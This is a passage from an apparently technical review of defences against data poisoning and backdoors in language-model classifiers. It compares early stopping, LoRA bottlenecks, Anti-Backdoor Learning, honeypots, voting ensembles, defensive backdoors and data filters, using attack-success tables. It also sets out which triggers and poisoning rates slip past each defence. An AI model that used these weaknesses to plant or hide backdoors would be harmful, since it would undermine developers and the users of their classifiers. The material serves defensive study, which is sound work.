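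Segura and colleagues found that the image poisons on which training loss fell fastest did the most damage, even when they judged each model by its best accuracy over 100 epochs. They recommend best accuracy as the standard measure for such poisons because it shows how much damage remains if a defender stops training at the best epoch. Their poisons alter whole datasets and plant no trigger, so the finding may not apply to backdoors, but it suggests that early stopping is less effective against attacks that models learn quickly.

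Early stopping could still make an attack harder. An attacker who has to plant five times as many examples needs more accounts or more access, and the defender has more chances to notice something odd. The attacker also doesn't know when the defender will stop training, so they would have to plant enough poison to work within the shortest training run the defender might plausibly use.

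## Do other limits on training work better?

Early stopping is one of several ways to keep a backdoor from forming without first finding the poisoned examples. A defender can also lower the learning rate, restrict how the model's parameters change, or reduce the influence of examples that look suspicious during training. In published tests, a lower learning rate worked no better than early stopping. Some more elaborate methods worked much better, but most depend on a setting that the defender has to choose without being able to measure the attack.

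### A lower learning rate

A lower learning rate makes each update smaller, which leaves the model closer to its pretrained state when training ends. Like early stopping, this defence relies on the model learning its task before it learns the trigger. Zhu and colleagues treat the two methods as roughly equivalent, since many epochs at a low rate should have about the same effect as a few epochs at a high one.

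Wan and colleagues cut the learning rate of their instruction-tuned model from 0.00001 to 0.000001 and still trained for ten epochs. Attack success fell from 92.8% to 29.9%, while validation accuracy fell by 8.0 points. Stopping after two epochs worked better, with attack success of 21.4% and an accuracy loss of 4.5 points. By the previous section's break-even calculation, the lower learning rate is justified only if the chance of an attack multiplied by the share of inputs containing the trigger exceeds 12.7%, twice the figure for early stopping.

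Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa for ten epochs at each of four learning rates on SST-2.

| Learning rate | Inserted sentence: clean accuracy | Inserted sentence: attack success | Bible style: clean accuracy | Bible style: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 94.78% | 100.00% | 94.23% | 86.18% |
| 0.000005 | 94.89% | 99.89% | 94.45% | 77.85% |
| 0.000001 | 93.03% | 94.08% | 93.30% | 61.18% |
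| 0.0000005 | 91.60% | 60.75% | 91.76% | 42.21% |

For the inserted sentence, these results can be compared directly with early stopping. Two epochs at a learning rate of 0.000005 and ten epochs at 0.000001 both gave 93.03% accuracy, but the attack succeeded 87% of the time after the two epochs and 94% after the ten. One epoch at 0.000005 gave 90.8% accuracy and 35% attack success, compared with 91.6% and 61% for ten epochs at a tenth of that rate. Training for ten epochs also takes more computing time, so lowering the rate has no clear advantage over stopping early.

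### Low-rank adaptation and a single bottleneck

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular and cheaper alternative to full fine-tuning, keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix *W*, it trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, and the model then uses

*W* + *BA*

Many of BERT's matrices have 768 rows and 768 columns. A *W* of this size contains about 590,000 numbers. With a rank of 8, *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, so training adjusts only about 12,300 numbers. Researchers who use this as a defence hope that these are enough to learn the task but not the trigger as well.

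Zhu and colleagues found that neither ordinary LoRA nor adapters, which are small trainable layers inserted into a fixed network, protected their classifiers. They argue that each of LoRA's corrections is limited, but a model contains many of them, and together they leave enough room for a backdoor.

*Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion. Its mathematical analysis and experiments indicate that LoRA resists backdoors better than full fine-tuning, but is more vulnerable to poisoning that simply lowers accuracy. This need not contradict the less favourable finding, because a method can resist backdoors better than full fine-tuning and still let a strong attack through. The mathematical analysis assumes infinitely wide networks that differ in only one layer, so it can't predict how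 much protection a real classifier would get.

Zhu and colleagues' solution is to put one bottleneck across all the corrections. They arrange every trainable number in the LoRA matrices or adapters into a single long list, then use a small network to generate the whole list:

trainable vector → bottleneck of 1 to 256 numbers → all the numbers in the add-on

Training adjusts the add-on indirectly, through this small network. With adapters and rare-word triggers on SST-2, narrowing the bottleneck from 32 numbers to 4 cut attack success from 97.15% to 8.11%, while accuracy fell only from 94.51% to 93.68%. Unpoisoned BERT models make the same errors on about 7% to 9% of inputs with these triggers, so hardly any of the backdoor seems to remain.

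The bottleneck was less effective against other triggers. In the LoRA version, the inserted sentence still worked 98% of the time with a bottleneck of 4 and 42% with a bottleneck of 1. For the Bible style, attack success stayed at about 60% at bottlenecks of 4, 2 and 1, although accuracy fell by 2.6 points from 4 to 1.

An attacker can also partly overcome the bottleneck by planting more poisoned examples. The very small add-on in the earlier comparison of poisoning rates was LoRA with a bottleneck of 1. Doubling the poisoning rate in that setup raised attack success for sentence-structure triggers from 42% to 66%.

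It isn't clear why the bottleneck works. The generating network's last layer has at least one trainable weight for every number in the add-on, so it could in principle produce any set of values, even from a bottleneck of 1. The bottleneck may therefore slow the model's learning without strictly limiting what it can learn. If so, it resembles a low learning rate more than the term "capacity" implies.

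The method also weakens rare patterns that the model is supposed to learn. When Zhu and colleagues trained on an unpoisoned mixture of many film reviews and a few news items, narrowing the bottleneck from 32 to 1 lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on the reviews and 24 points on the news items. An abuse filter trained this way could become much worse at recognising a rare kind of threat, with little change in its overall accuracy.

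### Does one setting work against every trigger?

Zhu and colleagues compared their approach with four other defences. ONION deletes words that look out of place, and Backdoor Keyword Identification removes training examples that contain suspicious words. STRIP and RAP flag texts whose predictions respond unusually when the text is altered. ONION, STRIP and RAP normally check the inputs to a finished model. Zhu and colleagues adapted them to check training data, which may have put these three defences at a disadvantage.

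In this comparison, Zhu and colleagues' approach had the lowest attack success for all four triggers, but its results appear to come from different settings for different attacks. The results for sentence structure and the inserted sentence match LoRA with a bottleneck of 1, while the Bible-style result matches full fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate. The rare-word result matches none of the settings in the paper's main tables. A defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't choose the best setting for each attack.

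Tang, Yuan and colleagues retested the approach in *Setting the Trap* (2023), using the default settings from a public code library. The table compares their attack success rates with the original ones.

| Trigger | Zhu and colleagues, as reported | Zhu and colleagues, bottleneck of 1 throughout | Best of the four other defences | Repeat by Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 7.9% | 11.6% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
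| Sentence structure | 42.1% | 42.1% | 86.3% | 59.1% |
| Inserted sentence | 42.2% | 42.2% | 87.6% | 52.2% |
| Bible style | 42.2% | 60.9% | 80.5% | 60.5% |

With a bottleneck of 1 throughout, the defence still clearly beats the others on three triggers, while ONION does slightly better on rare words. So the changing settings make the defence look stronger than it is, but they don't account for most of its lead.

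Tang and colleagues got less favourable results in their repeat. For the sentence-structure trigger, they measured 59.1% for this approach and 62.3% for STRIP, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. On IMDB film reviews, the same trigger still worked 76.5% of the time. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space*, object that limiting capacity requires careful tuning for each attack and still struggles with triggers such as sentence structure.

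### Anti-Backdoor Learning

Anti-Backdoor Learning, the defence that Li and colleagues built on their image results, starts from the opposite assumption, that the model learns poisoned examples first. It has two stages:

1. **Isolation:** The model trains for a limited number of epochs. Whenever the loss on an example falls below a chosen threshold, training pushes it back up. Examples that are easy to learn keep falling below the threshold, and the defender sets aside the 1% with the lowest loss.
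2. **Unlearning:** The model continues to train normally on the other examples, but training now raises the loss on the isolated ones.

The second stage therefore minimises

average loss on the remaining examples − average loss on the isolated examples

The defender doesn't need to isolate every poisoned example, because unlearning the trigger from some of them should weaken its effect wherever it appears. But if most of the isolated examples are clean, the second stage has little effect on the backdoor.

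He and colleagues tested the method on BERT with a poisoning rate of 20%. Without a defence, every attack in the table succeeded at least 94% of the time.

| Trigger | SST-2 | OLID | AG News | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 0.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| Inserted sentence | 0.5% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 98.9% |
| Sentence structure | 92.6% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Synonym choice | 97.5% | 95.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

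The method either removed the attack or did almost nothing, and no trigger was consistently easy or hard to remove. On SST-2 it worked against rare words and the inserted sentence, while on AG News it worked only against the other two triggers. On OLID it failed every time. A defender who tested the method on their own backdoor would therefore learn little about whether it would work against an attacker's trigger.

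The poisoning rate can also determine whether the defence works. With synonym triggers on QNLI, attack success was at most 0.2% when 5% or more of the data was poisoned, but 93.9% when only 1% was. He et al. attribute the failure at 1% to isolating the wrong examples.

An attack success rate near zero suggests that unlearning has gone too far and taught the model to avoid the target label whenever the trigger appears. Even an unpoisoned model mistakenly gives the target label to 7.0% of the rare-word inputs on SST-2 and 13.4% of the synonym inputs on QNLI. A model that avoids the label might misclassify texts that contain the trigger and whose correct label is the target label, an error that the attack success rate doesn't measure. On SST-2, the two successful defences also lowered accuracy by about three points.

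Tang and colleagues had worse results with RoBERTa, on which the attacks still succeeded 67% to 91% of the time. After one epoch, only 2% to 6% of the isolated examples were poisoned. If the poisoning rate was 5%, as in most of their experiments, selecting examples at random would have worked about as well. After ten epochs, the share was still below 16%. Tang and colleagues conclude that the method suits image networks trained from scratch, because pretrained language models learn the task before the trigger. That doesn't explain why He and colleagues succeeded with BERT, which is also pretrained. Their poisoning rate of 20% may have made the triggers much easier to learn.

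### A honeypot for the trigger

Tang and colleagues' own defence depends on which layers of a language model can detect the trigger. The lower layers mostly represent words, phrases and grammar, while the meaning needed to judge sentiment emerges in higher layers. When they trained a small classifier on the output of RoBERTa's lower layers, it fitted the poisoned examples within a few hundred steps but learned the sentiment task poorly.

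They use such a classifier as a honeypot, a part of the network intended to absorb the backdoor. The procedure has four steps:

1. Attach the honeypot to the first layer of the language model.
2. Train the honeypot alone for one epoch, with a loss that gives more weight to examples it already classifies confidently.
3. Train the main classifier, leaving out examples that the honeypot finds much easier than the main classifier does.
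4. Discard the honeypot.

The honeypot's loss is (1 − *p*^0.5) / 0.5, where *p* is again the probability it gives to the label in the dataset. Compared with the usual loss, this multiplies each example's effect on training by √*p*. An example with *p* = 90% keeps 95% of its usual effect, and one with *p* = 10% keeps 32%. The honeypot therefore mainly learns what is easy to learn from the lower layers, which is mostly the trigger.

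For the third step, the researchers calculate a ratio for each example:

ratio = honeypot's loss on the example / main classifier's average recent loss

The honeypot defence leaves an example out of the main classifier's training when the example's honeypot loss, divided by the main classifier's average loss, is below 0.1. If that average is 0.5, a poisoned example with a honeypot loss of 0.01 has a ratio of 0.02 and is left out. A clean example with a honeypot loss of 0.6 has a ratio of 1.2 and stays in.

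| Trigger (RoBERTa, SST-2) | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with honeypot | Attack success with honeypot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 94.6% | 93.7% | 6.6% |
| Inserted sentence | 94.4% | 92.4% | 7.7% |
| Bible style | 93.9% | 93.2% | 20.9% |
| Sentence structure | 94.5% | 93.3% | 22.9% |

Every attack succeeded 100% of the time without the defence. Some of the remaining errors are probably not due to the backdoor, since in other studies unpoisoned BERT models misclassified 10% to 25% of the inputs with altered sentence structure. For the inserted sentence, the break-even value is 2.2%, about a third of the figure for stopping after one epoch in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. The honeypot also used the same settings for all four triggers.

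However, the results depend heavily on two of those settings. With rare words on SST-2, lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 raised attack success from 6.5% to 34.6%, while raising it to 0.4 lowered accuracy to 83.5%. A defender would notice the loss of accuracy if the threshold were too high, but would have no sign that it was too low. Training the honeypot too briefly is just as hard to notice. The attack worked every time after 200 steps of preparation and 8.6% of the time after 400, with almost the same accuracy.

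Tang and colleagues also tested attacks modified to make the poisoned examples harder for the honeypot to learn. Attack success stayed below 25%, even when they combined three modifications. This is stronger evidence than most defences in this section have, though the researchers designed the tests for their own method and used only one kind of trigger.

The honeypot mainly assumes that poisoned examples share a feature visible in the lower layers. The examples that Wallace and colleagues designed to avoid the trigger phrase may not, because they need not have any particular word or sentence pattern in common. The honeypot has also not been tested on correct-label poisoning. It could still learn the trigger from such examples, but the main classifier would also fit them easily, so the ratio might not fall below the threshold.

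### Scaling the task's frequency

Wu and colleagues also assume that models learn the trigger faster than the task, and they try to reverse the order. They explain the difference by frequency, meaning how quickly a function's output changes as its input changes. A backdoor has a low frequency because it gives the same label to every text with the trigger. Sentiment has a higher frequency because a single word can reverse it. Neural networks tend to learn low-frequency patterns first, and in a pilot experiment BERT fit rare-word and inserted-sentence triggers faster than the sentiment task.

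MuScleLoRA combines three measures, including low-rank adaptation, which limits how the model can change. Another measure multiplies values inside one of the low-rank corrections by several scaling factors. If a function varies too quickly to learn easily, multiplying its input by ten lets the network learn a function that varies a tenth as quickly and still produce the same output.

The third measure needs a few dozen examples that the defender trusts. At each step, the training program calculates the direction that would improve the model on the untrusted data, *g*, and the one that would improve it on the trusted data, *g*c. It then updates the model in a mixture of two directions:

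update = (1 − *μ*) × (|*g* · *g*c| / ‖*g*c‖²) × *g*c + *μ* × *g*

The value of *μ* starts at zero and rises during training, so at first the poisoned examples can change the length of each step but not its direction. The untrusted data has more influence later because a few dozen trusted examples are too few to teach the task well.

Wu and colleagues report average attack success below 15% for four types of trigger, including sentence structure and style, across several datasets and models with up to 7 billion parameters. The method is practical for many developers because labelling a few dozen examples costs little. But its protection depends on those examples being clean, and a defender who picks them from the poisoned dataset might include some of the attacker's.

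### Voting among separately trained models

Another defence is to split the training set into separate parts, train a classifier on each and take a majority vote. This makes no assumption about which pattern a model learns first. A poisoned example can influence only the classifier trained on its part. If 90 of 100 classifiers label a review negative, an attacker has to change at least 41 votes to get a positive majority, and so needs at least 41 poisoned examples.

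Gupta and Krishna (2023), in *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, adapted this method from image classification. They also tested a version in which the separate models relabel the whole training set with probabilities and a single new model learns from those labels, so the defender then has to run only one model. The table shows results for this version against wrong-label poisoning with rare words on BERT. Enron is a set of emails for spam detection, and MNLI is a set of sentence pairs for testing whether one sentence follows from the other.

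| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with defence | Attack success with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 5 | 95.3% | 94.4% | 83.5% |
| SST-2 | 100 | 95.3% | 88.3% | 13.6% |
| MNLI | 2 | 84.3% | 83.8% | 81.1% |
| MNLI | 20 | 84.3% | 79.5% | 10.0% |
| Enron | 5 | 99.4% | 98.1% | 65.6% |
| Enron | 100 | 99.4% | 96.7% | 11.8% |

On SST-2, a model with 88.3% accuracy gets 11.7% of ordinary inputs wrong, so the backdoor may account for only about two points of the 13.6%. On Enron, the ordinary error rate was 3.3%, so more of the backdoor seems to have remained.

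Splitting the data works where adding clean data doesn't because it reduces the number of poisoned examples that each model trains on. Fewer than 300 poisoned examples were enough for a perfect attack on SST-2. Splitting them among 100 models leaves each with about three or fewer, although the poisoning rate is unchanged. The guarantee from counting votes doesn't apply, since 300 examples could reach all 100 models. The defence worked because three or so examples seldom create a backdoor.

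The method also worked against correct-label poisoning, which needed about ten times as many poisoned examples on SST-2. Attack success fell to 13.3%, with accuracy at 87.7%. This result is an exception to the conclusion of the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) that most training-time defences are largely ineffective against correct-label and other stealthy attacks.

The voting method lowers accuracy, because each model trains on only about 600 examples when SST-2 is split into 100 parts. The seven-point loss gives a break-even value of 8.1%, worse than the 6.3% for early stopping in Wan and colleagues' experiment. Training also takes longer. Gupta and Krishna needed 1.5 hours for an ordinary SST-2 model and 13.2 hours for the voting method with just 20 parts. A developer with much more data could keep the parts large and might lose less accuracy.

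### Planting a defensive backdoor

A recent defence for instruction-tuned models deliberately adds more poisoned data. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, assume that a model with several backdoors represents them in overlapping ways, so that removing known ones also disrupts an unknown one. The defender plants four backdoors during instruction tuning, each linking a rare word to a string of nonsense. The examples used to plant them make up 4% of the training data.

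Next, the defender fine-tunes the model on 128 clean examples, with and without the defensive triggers. The training program adds a term to the usual loss:

−0.1 × log σ(*P*(correct answer) / *P*(nonsense))

Both probabilities are for an instruction that contains a defensive trigger, and σ converts their ratio into a number between 0 and 1. The term is smaller when the model favours the correct answer, so training teaches the model to ignore the defensive triggers.

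The attacker controlled 20% of the training data and planted backdoors that made models insult users or refuse to answer. Across four types of trigger, attack success fell from 84–96% to at most 3.7% on Llama2-7B, and from 36–89% to at most 1.8% on Qwen3-8B. The clean examples alone don't account for the drop. When Kim and Lee fine-tuned the poisoned Llama model on the same 128 examples without the defensive backdoors, three of the four insult attacks still worked at least 80% of the time.

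The backdoors also appeared to merge. The attacker's and defender's triggers changed the model's internal representations in partly similar directions, with an average overlap of 25% to 37%, compared with 0.1% or less for random directions. Before the second stage, the defender's triggers sometimes also produced the attacker's behaviour.

The defence depended heavily on the number of defensive triggers. In a smaller Qwen model with the insulting backdoor, two or four triggers kept attack success below 2%. With one trigger, the sentence-structure attack still worked 99% of the time, and with six, success rates for the four attacks ranged from 39% to 97%. Kim and Lee suggest that too many defensive triggers train the model to respond abnormally to anything unusual, including the attacker's trigger. Because defenders don't know the attack, they would have trouble choosing a safe number.

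These experiments measured generated text, for which the defender can choose any nonsense output. A sentiment classifier has only two labels, so its defensive triggers would have to map to one of those or to an added label. Kim and Lee did not test whether the backdoors would still merge in such a classifier.

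## Can poisoned examples be found in the training data?

A filter gives every training example a score for how suspicious it looks. The defender deletes the highest-scoring examples, or has someone read them first, and trains the classifier on the rest. Filters differ mainly in what they base the score on. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025), a review, lists neuron activations and training losses among the places where detection methods search for a distinctive pattern left by a trigger. Other filters use only the text and its label.

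Two error rates describe how well a filter works. The missed-poison rate is the share of poisoned examples that it leaves in the dataset, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean examples that it removes. Deleting a third of the dataset at random gives a false-alarm rate of 33% and a missed-poison rate of 67%. The two rates of a random filter always add to 100%, so a filter is useful only if its rates add to well below that.

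### Odd wording

Wallace and colleagues tried to find the examples that they had hidden best, the ones that share no words with the trigger phrase. The automated search behind these examples often produces text that isn't fluent English. The researchers therefore ranked the training data by perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token, given the tokens before it)

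If the language model gives every token a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. Garbled sentences have higher perplexity than fluent, predictable ones. Wallace and colleagues measured perplexity with GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. They excluded SST-2's sentence fragments, leaving 6,970 examples to rank, 50 of them poisoned.

A defender who read the 622 examples with the highest perplexity, about 9% of the set, would find 18 of the 50 poisoned ones. That is about four times the 4.5 expected from reading 622 examples at random (622 × 50 / 6,970), but 32 poisoned examples would remain in the dataset. The ranking does no better because film critics write many complicated sentences that also have high perplexity. Deleting all 622 examples without reading them would save labour but also remove 604 clean sentences, or 8.7% of the clean data.

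Wallace and colleagues counted the poisoned examples they found but did not retrain the classifier without them, so the strength of the remaining backdoor is unknown. They also tested only poisoned examples that omit the trigger phrase. An attacker who includes the phrase can use ordinary sentences, whose perplexity would not stand out.

Inserted rare words should be easier to catch, since they make a sentence less fluent. ONION uses a language model to find and delete out-of-place words, but the evidence on how well it works is mixed. Zhu and colleagues found that it cut the success rate of a rare-word attack on SST-2 to about 10%. In *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the same kind of attack succeeded every time despite ONION. The second study poisoned 20% of the data instead of 10% and inserted several rare words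 per text, but neither study shows whether these differences explain the gap.

### Distance from known errors

A defender who has discovered the trigger can use it to look for poisoned examples that don't contain it. The studio in the earlier example might have a list of scathing reviews that its classifier labelled positive. Wallace and colleagues use the model's internal representation of each text, a long list of numbers, to calculate the straight-line distance from every training example to the nearest of these misclassified reviews. The defender then reads the closest training examples first.

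This method found 42 of the 50 poisoned examples after 1,555 inspections, compared with about 11 when reading in random order. The table compares both rankings with Wan and colleagues' loss filter, which is described below.

| Signal | Examples inspected | Poisoned examples found | Expected at random | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 622 of 6,970 | 18 of 50 | 4.5 | 4.0 times |
| Distance from known errors | 1,555 of 6,970 | 42 of 50 | 11.2 | 3.8 times |
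| High loss after two epochs | about 315 of 5,000 | 50 of 100 | 6.3 | 7.9 times |

The distance ranking came closer to the best possible result than the perplexity ranking did, although its improvement over random inspection was slightly smaller. In 1,555 inspections, it found 3.8 times as many poisoned examples as random inspection would, and a perfect ranking would find all 50, or 4.5 times as many. In 622 inspections, the perplexity ranking found four times as many as random inspection would, and a perfect ranking would find 11 times as many.

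The last few poisoned examples take the most work to find. Wallace and colleagues report that finding some of them requires inspecting up to half of the training data. At ten seconds per example, reading 1,555 examples, or 22% of the dataset, would take a little over four hours, which a company could easily manage. Reading 22% of a dataset of ten million examples would take about 6,000 hours.

The method has to use the poisoned model's representations, because some of the poisoned examples lay close to the trigger sentences only after poisoning. Before searching, the defender therefore has to train a backdoored classifier, notice its errors and work out which phrase causes them.

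### High loss

A poisoned example with a false label has a high loss as long as the model has learned the task but not the trigger. Wan and colleagues used this to filter a dataset containing 100 such examples. They trained their three-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model for two epochs, calculated its loss on every training example and deleted those with the highest loss. Deleting 6.3% of the dataset removed half of the poisoned examples.

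Retraining the model on the remaining data reduced attack success from 92.8% to 35.2% and validation accuracy by 3.0 points. By the earlier break-even calculation, this filter is worthwhile when the chance of an attack multiplied by the share of triggered inputs exceeds 5.2%, compared with 6.3% for stopping the same model after two epochs. The filter leaves more of the backdoor in place than early stopping does, but it reduces accuracy less.

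Much of the accuracy loss probably comes from deleting about 265 clean examples, which are likely to include unusual ones that are most useful for training. Reading the 315 flagged examples and restoring the clean ones might avoid most of the loss, because a reader would recognise the false labels.

How well the filter works depends heavily on when the defender measures the loss. By the sixth epoch, the poisoned examples no longer stood out. Using that model, a defender would have to delete 53.2% of the dataset to remove half of the poison, which is slightly worse than deleting at random. Loss also separates poisoned examples from clean ones less well before any fine-tuning. The defender has no sure way to tell which epoch to use, although an early model whose validation accuracy has just levelled off seems the best guess.

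### High loss or low loss?

Anti-Backdoor Learning and several of the filters below do the opposite and treat unusually low loss as a sign of poison. High loss can identify wrong-label poison early in training, and low loss can identify it later, because the loss on these examples falls close to zero once the model has learned the trigger. It may then be lower than on most clean examples, since a trigger predicts its label more reliably than the text of a film review does. While the loss is falling, the poisoned examples pass through the middle of the ranking, where neither method can detect them. Wan and colleagues' six-epoch model seems to have been at about this stage.

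Removing high-loss examples should work best when the poisoned examples are few, have false labels and contain a trigger that the model learns slowly. Removing low-loss examples should work best when there are thousands of poisoned examples or the trigger is conspicuous, so that the model learns it within the first epoch or two. If a defender chooses the wrong one, the filter deletes clean examples and keeps the poisoned ones, which raises the poisoning rate.

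Correct-label poisoning is a problem for both signals. The text supports the label, so a poisoned example can have a low loss, just like an ordinary favourable review. Wan and colleagues choose correct-label examples that are hard for another model to classify, which might raise the loss somewhat, but the filtering result they report is for false labels.

### Words that predict the label too well

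In their 2023 study, He and colleagues detect poisoned examples by counting words and labels, without training a model. They reason that a backdoor is a spurious correlation, meaning that a simple feature is linked to a label for reasons unrelated to the task. A model trained to judge whether one sentence contradicts another may similarly learn that the word "never" signals a contradiction. Few earlier studies had approached backdoors this way, according to *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*.

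For each word, the method compares how often a label accompanies the word with how often the label occurs overall:

*z* = (label's share among examples with the word − label's share overall) / √(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*)

Here *s* is the label's overall share and *n* is the number of examples that contain the word. In a dataset with equal numbers of both labels, a word that appears in 100 examples, 60 of them positive, has a *z* of 2. A trigger that appears in 10,000 examples, all with the target label, has a *z* of 100. The defender flags words whose *z* is at least 18 standard deviations from the average and deletes every example that contains a flagged word and has the suspicious label. A second version counts grammatical patterns instead of words, and a third applies both filters in turn.

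At a poisoning rate of 20%, the word filter caught every rare-word and inserted-sentence example in four datasets. With both word and grammar filters applied, these attacks succeeded about as often as an unpoisoned BERT makes the same errors. The word filter also caught about 99% of the sentence-structure examples in three datasets, probably because sentences paraphrased into the same pattern share words such as "if" and "when".

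Filtering sometimes removed many clean examples. On SST-2, the word filter removed 24.6% of them when the trigger was an inserted sentence, presumably because that sentence consists of everyday words that reviewers also use. Even so, filtering with both words and grammar lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 points on average.

The filter works only when many poisoned examples share a visible feature. Synonym triggers spread the signal over many words, and when He and colleagues later tested the filter on them, it missed 81.5% of the poisoned examples in SST-2. The attack still succeeded at least 94% of the time on all four datasets. The filter should also miss the examples that Wallace and colleagues designed to avoid the trigger phrase, unless those examples share other words.

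A small number of poisoned examples could escape the filter even if they all contain the trigger phrase. In a balanced dataset, a word that always appears with the same label has a score, *z*, equal to the square root of *n*, the number of examples containing it. Fifty poisoned examples give the trigger a score of about 7, while chance alone gives scores a standard deviation of about 1. An ordinary word such as "dull" could score higher. If it appeared in 500 examples, 90% of them negative, its score would be about 18. A trigger would have to appear in at least 320 or so examples to cross a threshold set at that level, so the attack with 50 examples and a 100% success rate would probably go unnoticed.

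In *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat backdoors as memorised words, phrases, structures or styles, and find that models memorise these elements more strongly when they appear more often in the training data. Repeating a trigger therefore strengthens the backdoor, but it also raises the trigger's *z*, so this filter works best against the attackers who use the most poison.

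In principle, the correlation filter should also detect correct-label poisoning, which most other signals miss. The trigger accompanies the target label whether or not that label is true, and the filter's formula doesn't depend on whether it is. He et al. tested the filter only on false labels, so this remains a prediction.

### Catching 93% of the poison

On AG News, the combined filter missed 7.2% of the sentence-structure examples, and the attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time. At a 20% poisoning rate, 21,600 of the dataset's 108,000 examples are poisoned, so the filter left about 1,550 of them in place, far more than an attacker needs. The percentage missed is therefore hard to interpret without the number of poisoned examples that remain.

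The poisoned examples that a filter misses can also affect some models more than others. The correlation filter doesn't depend on a model, so every classifier trained after it gets the same data. When He and colleagues trained the smaller BERT on the filtered QNLI data, the sentence-structure attack succeeded 19.1% of the time, but when they trained the smaller RoBERTa, it succeeded 60.3% of the time. A defender who tests a filter with one model and deploys another could badly overestimate the protection.

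### Clusters of internal representations

A backdoored model gives a poisoned example and a genuine one the same label for different reasons, and this difference may show up in its internal representations. He and colleagues tested two methods from 2018 based on this idea. Clustering divides the examples into groups with similar representations and discards the suspicious group. Principal component analysis flags examples that lie far along the directions in which the representations vary most.

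Principal component analysis detected poisoned examples no better than chance. With rare words as triggers on SST-2, its false-alarm rate was 33.4% and its missed-poison rate was 66.2%. These add up to 99.6%, and random guessing would give 100%. On QNLI the sum was exactly 100%.

Clustering worked well on some datasets but made others worse. With 20% of the data poisoned, it missed between 0.7% and 7.7% of the poisoned examples in SST-2. On AG News with an inserted sentence as the trigger, it kept every poisoned example and removed 32.3% of the clean ones, which raised the poisoning rate from 20% to 27%. The poisoned examples may well have formed a group, but the method discarded the wrong one.

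In *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) avoid guessing which group is clean by using a small set of trusted examples to estimate where clean text lies in each layer of the model. They then measure how far a new text is from the nearest class in each layer, rescale the distances so that layers are comparable, and use the largest as the score. Checking every layer matters because the best one depends on the attack. When the trigger was an inserted sentence, a random poisoned text was farther from clean data than a random clean text 99.9% of the time in BERT's tenth layer, but only 75.2% of the time in its twelfth and last.

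Chen and colleagues built this score to screen the inputs of a finished model, and He and colleagues adapted it to training data. It missed at most 2.4% of the poisoned examples in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and trigger. With the sentence-structure trigger on SST-2, it missed 80.9%.

These results are for a 20% poisoning rate. The next table shows how much sentence-structure poison three filters missed in QNLI at lower rates.

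| Poisoning rate | Clustering | Distance from trusted data | Word correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.3% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 100.0% | 74.8% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 24.7% | 40.2% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 2.4% | 0.5% |

At a 1% poisoning rate, the attack succeeded 87.1% of the time without a defence and 87.0% after clustering. A method that splits the data along its largest difference finds the poison only if the poisoned group is large. In a less heavily poisoned dataset, the largest difference is probably between two kinds of clean text. Counting words avoids this problem if the trigger appears often enough.

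### SEEP: confident seeds and their neighbours

SEEP, which He and colleagues published in 2024, combines training dynamics with internal representations. As described earlier, the examples that a model fits most confidently include many poisoned ones, but confidence alone fails to find most synonym triggers. SEEP uses the most confident examples only as a starting point:

1. Fine-tune a classifier on the whole dataset for three epochs and record the probability *p* that it gives to each example's label after every epoch.
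2. Calculate the average of 1 / (1 − *p*) for each example and take the top 1% as seeds.
3. Represent every example by the output of the model's last hidden layer after the final epoch.
4. For each suspect found so far, add the five nearest examples that are not yet suspects.
5. Repeat the fourth step until the newly added examples are no longer similar to the seeds.
6. Delete all the suspects and train a new classifier on the rest.

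In the fifth step, the researchers estimate how densely the seeds fill each region of the representation space. The search stops when the average density around the new suspects drops below a fixed threshold. The procedure still keeps that last group as suspects, which may explain some of the clean examples it discards.

The defender doesn't need trusted examples or need to know the trigger, but has to do one more training run and search for neighbours. He and colleagues chose the settings using the rare-word attack on SST-2 and used them unchanged for every other attack and dataset, so the results for other triggers do not depend on tuning that a real defender could not do.

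At a 20% poisoning rate, SEEP missed at most 0.11% of the poisoned rare-word and inserted-sentence examples in any dataset. After retraining, these attacks succeeded about as often as an unpoisoned model makes the same errors. The table shows the results for the two harder triggers.

| Dataset and trigger | Missed poison | False alarms | Attack success after SEEP | Unpoisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
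| SST-2, sentence structure | 0.10% | 5.76% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| SST-2, synonyms | 9.53% | 5.73% | 29.4% | 22.4% |
| OLID, sentence structure | 0.38% | 9.83% | 57.8% | 56.5% |
| OLID, synonyms | 6.33% | 1.26% | 76.9% | 49.6% |
| AG News, sentence structure | 0.25% | 7.62% | 9.9% | 4.1% |
| AG News, synonyms | 0.62% | 10.55% | 20.1% | 1.3% |
| QNLI, sentence structure | 1.60% | 0.71% | 13.3% | 3.6% |
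| QNLI, synonyms | 0.25% | 0.50% | 15.6% | 13.4% |

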